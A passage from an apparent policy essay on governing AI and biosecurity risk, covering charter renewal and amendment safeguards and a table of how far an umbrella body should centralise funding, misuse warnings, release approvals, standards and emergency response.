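A renewal can also become a formality, especially if most voters depend on the body's grants. An outside review should take place at least a year before the vote, and members that receive little or no money from the body should have to approve the renewal separately. If they refuse, the warning service should keep running until another host takes it over. The body could lose its other powers on the expiry date.

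The people these rules restrain should not be able to change them easily. If the board can change the charter by a simple majority, it can remove the cap on donations at the same meeting where it accepts a huge gift. Changes to the safeguards should require the support of perhaps three-quarters of the members and a delay long enough for opponents to leave. That would also make it harder to correct a badly written rule, so the first version of the rules should probably expire after two or three years.

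### How far to centralise each task

With these limits, an umbrella organisation could do a lot in some areas and very little in others. The table is based on having one body for AI and another for disease, with a joint unit for the overlap.

| Task | Degree of centralisation | What the centre would do | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing projects and distributing money | Low | Keep a register of grants, refusals and trial results; funders keep separate budgets and selectors | One mistaken theory or one donor's collapse should not affect every project |
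| Collecting warnings of misuse and attack | High for information, low for decisions | Match reports in one place for each field, with a backup host; members decide how to respond | Weak signals may form a pattern only when somebody sees them together |
| Deciding who may publish or use dangerous knowledge and models | Low for routine access, high for irreversible releases | Run an independent panel for appeals, whose approval, with a government's, is needed before an irreversible release | Companies can cut off a user quickly, but nobody can recall a published method |
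| Setting common safety standards | Medium | Agree on minimum rules and run disguised tests; countries enforce the rules and may add stricter ones | Attackers look for the least careful supplier, but a worldwide rulebook would be slow to agree and to correct |
| Leading the response to an emergency | High but temporary | Support one leader in each country, who can move money and staff for a fixed period; several suppliers stay ready | Delay costs lives, but one faulty test or software repair should not stop the whole response |
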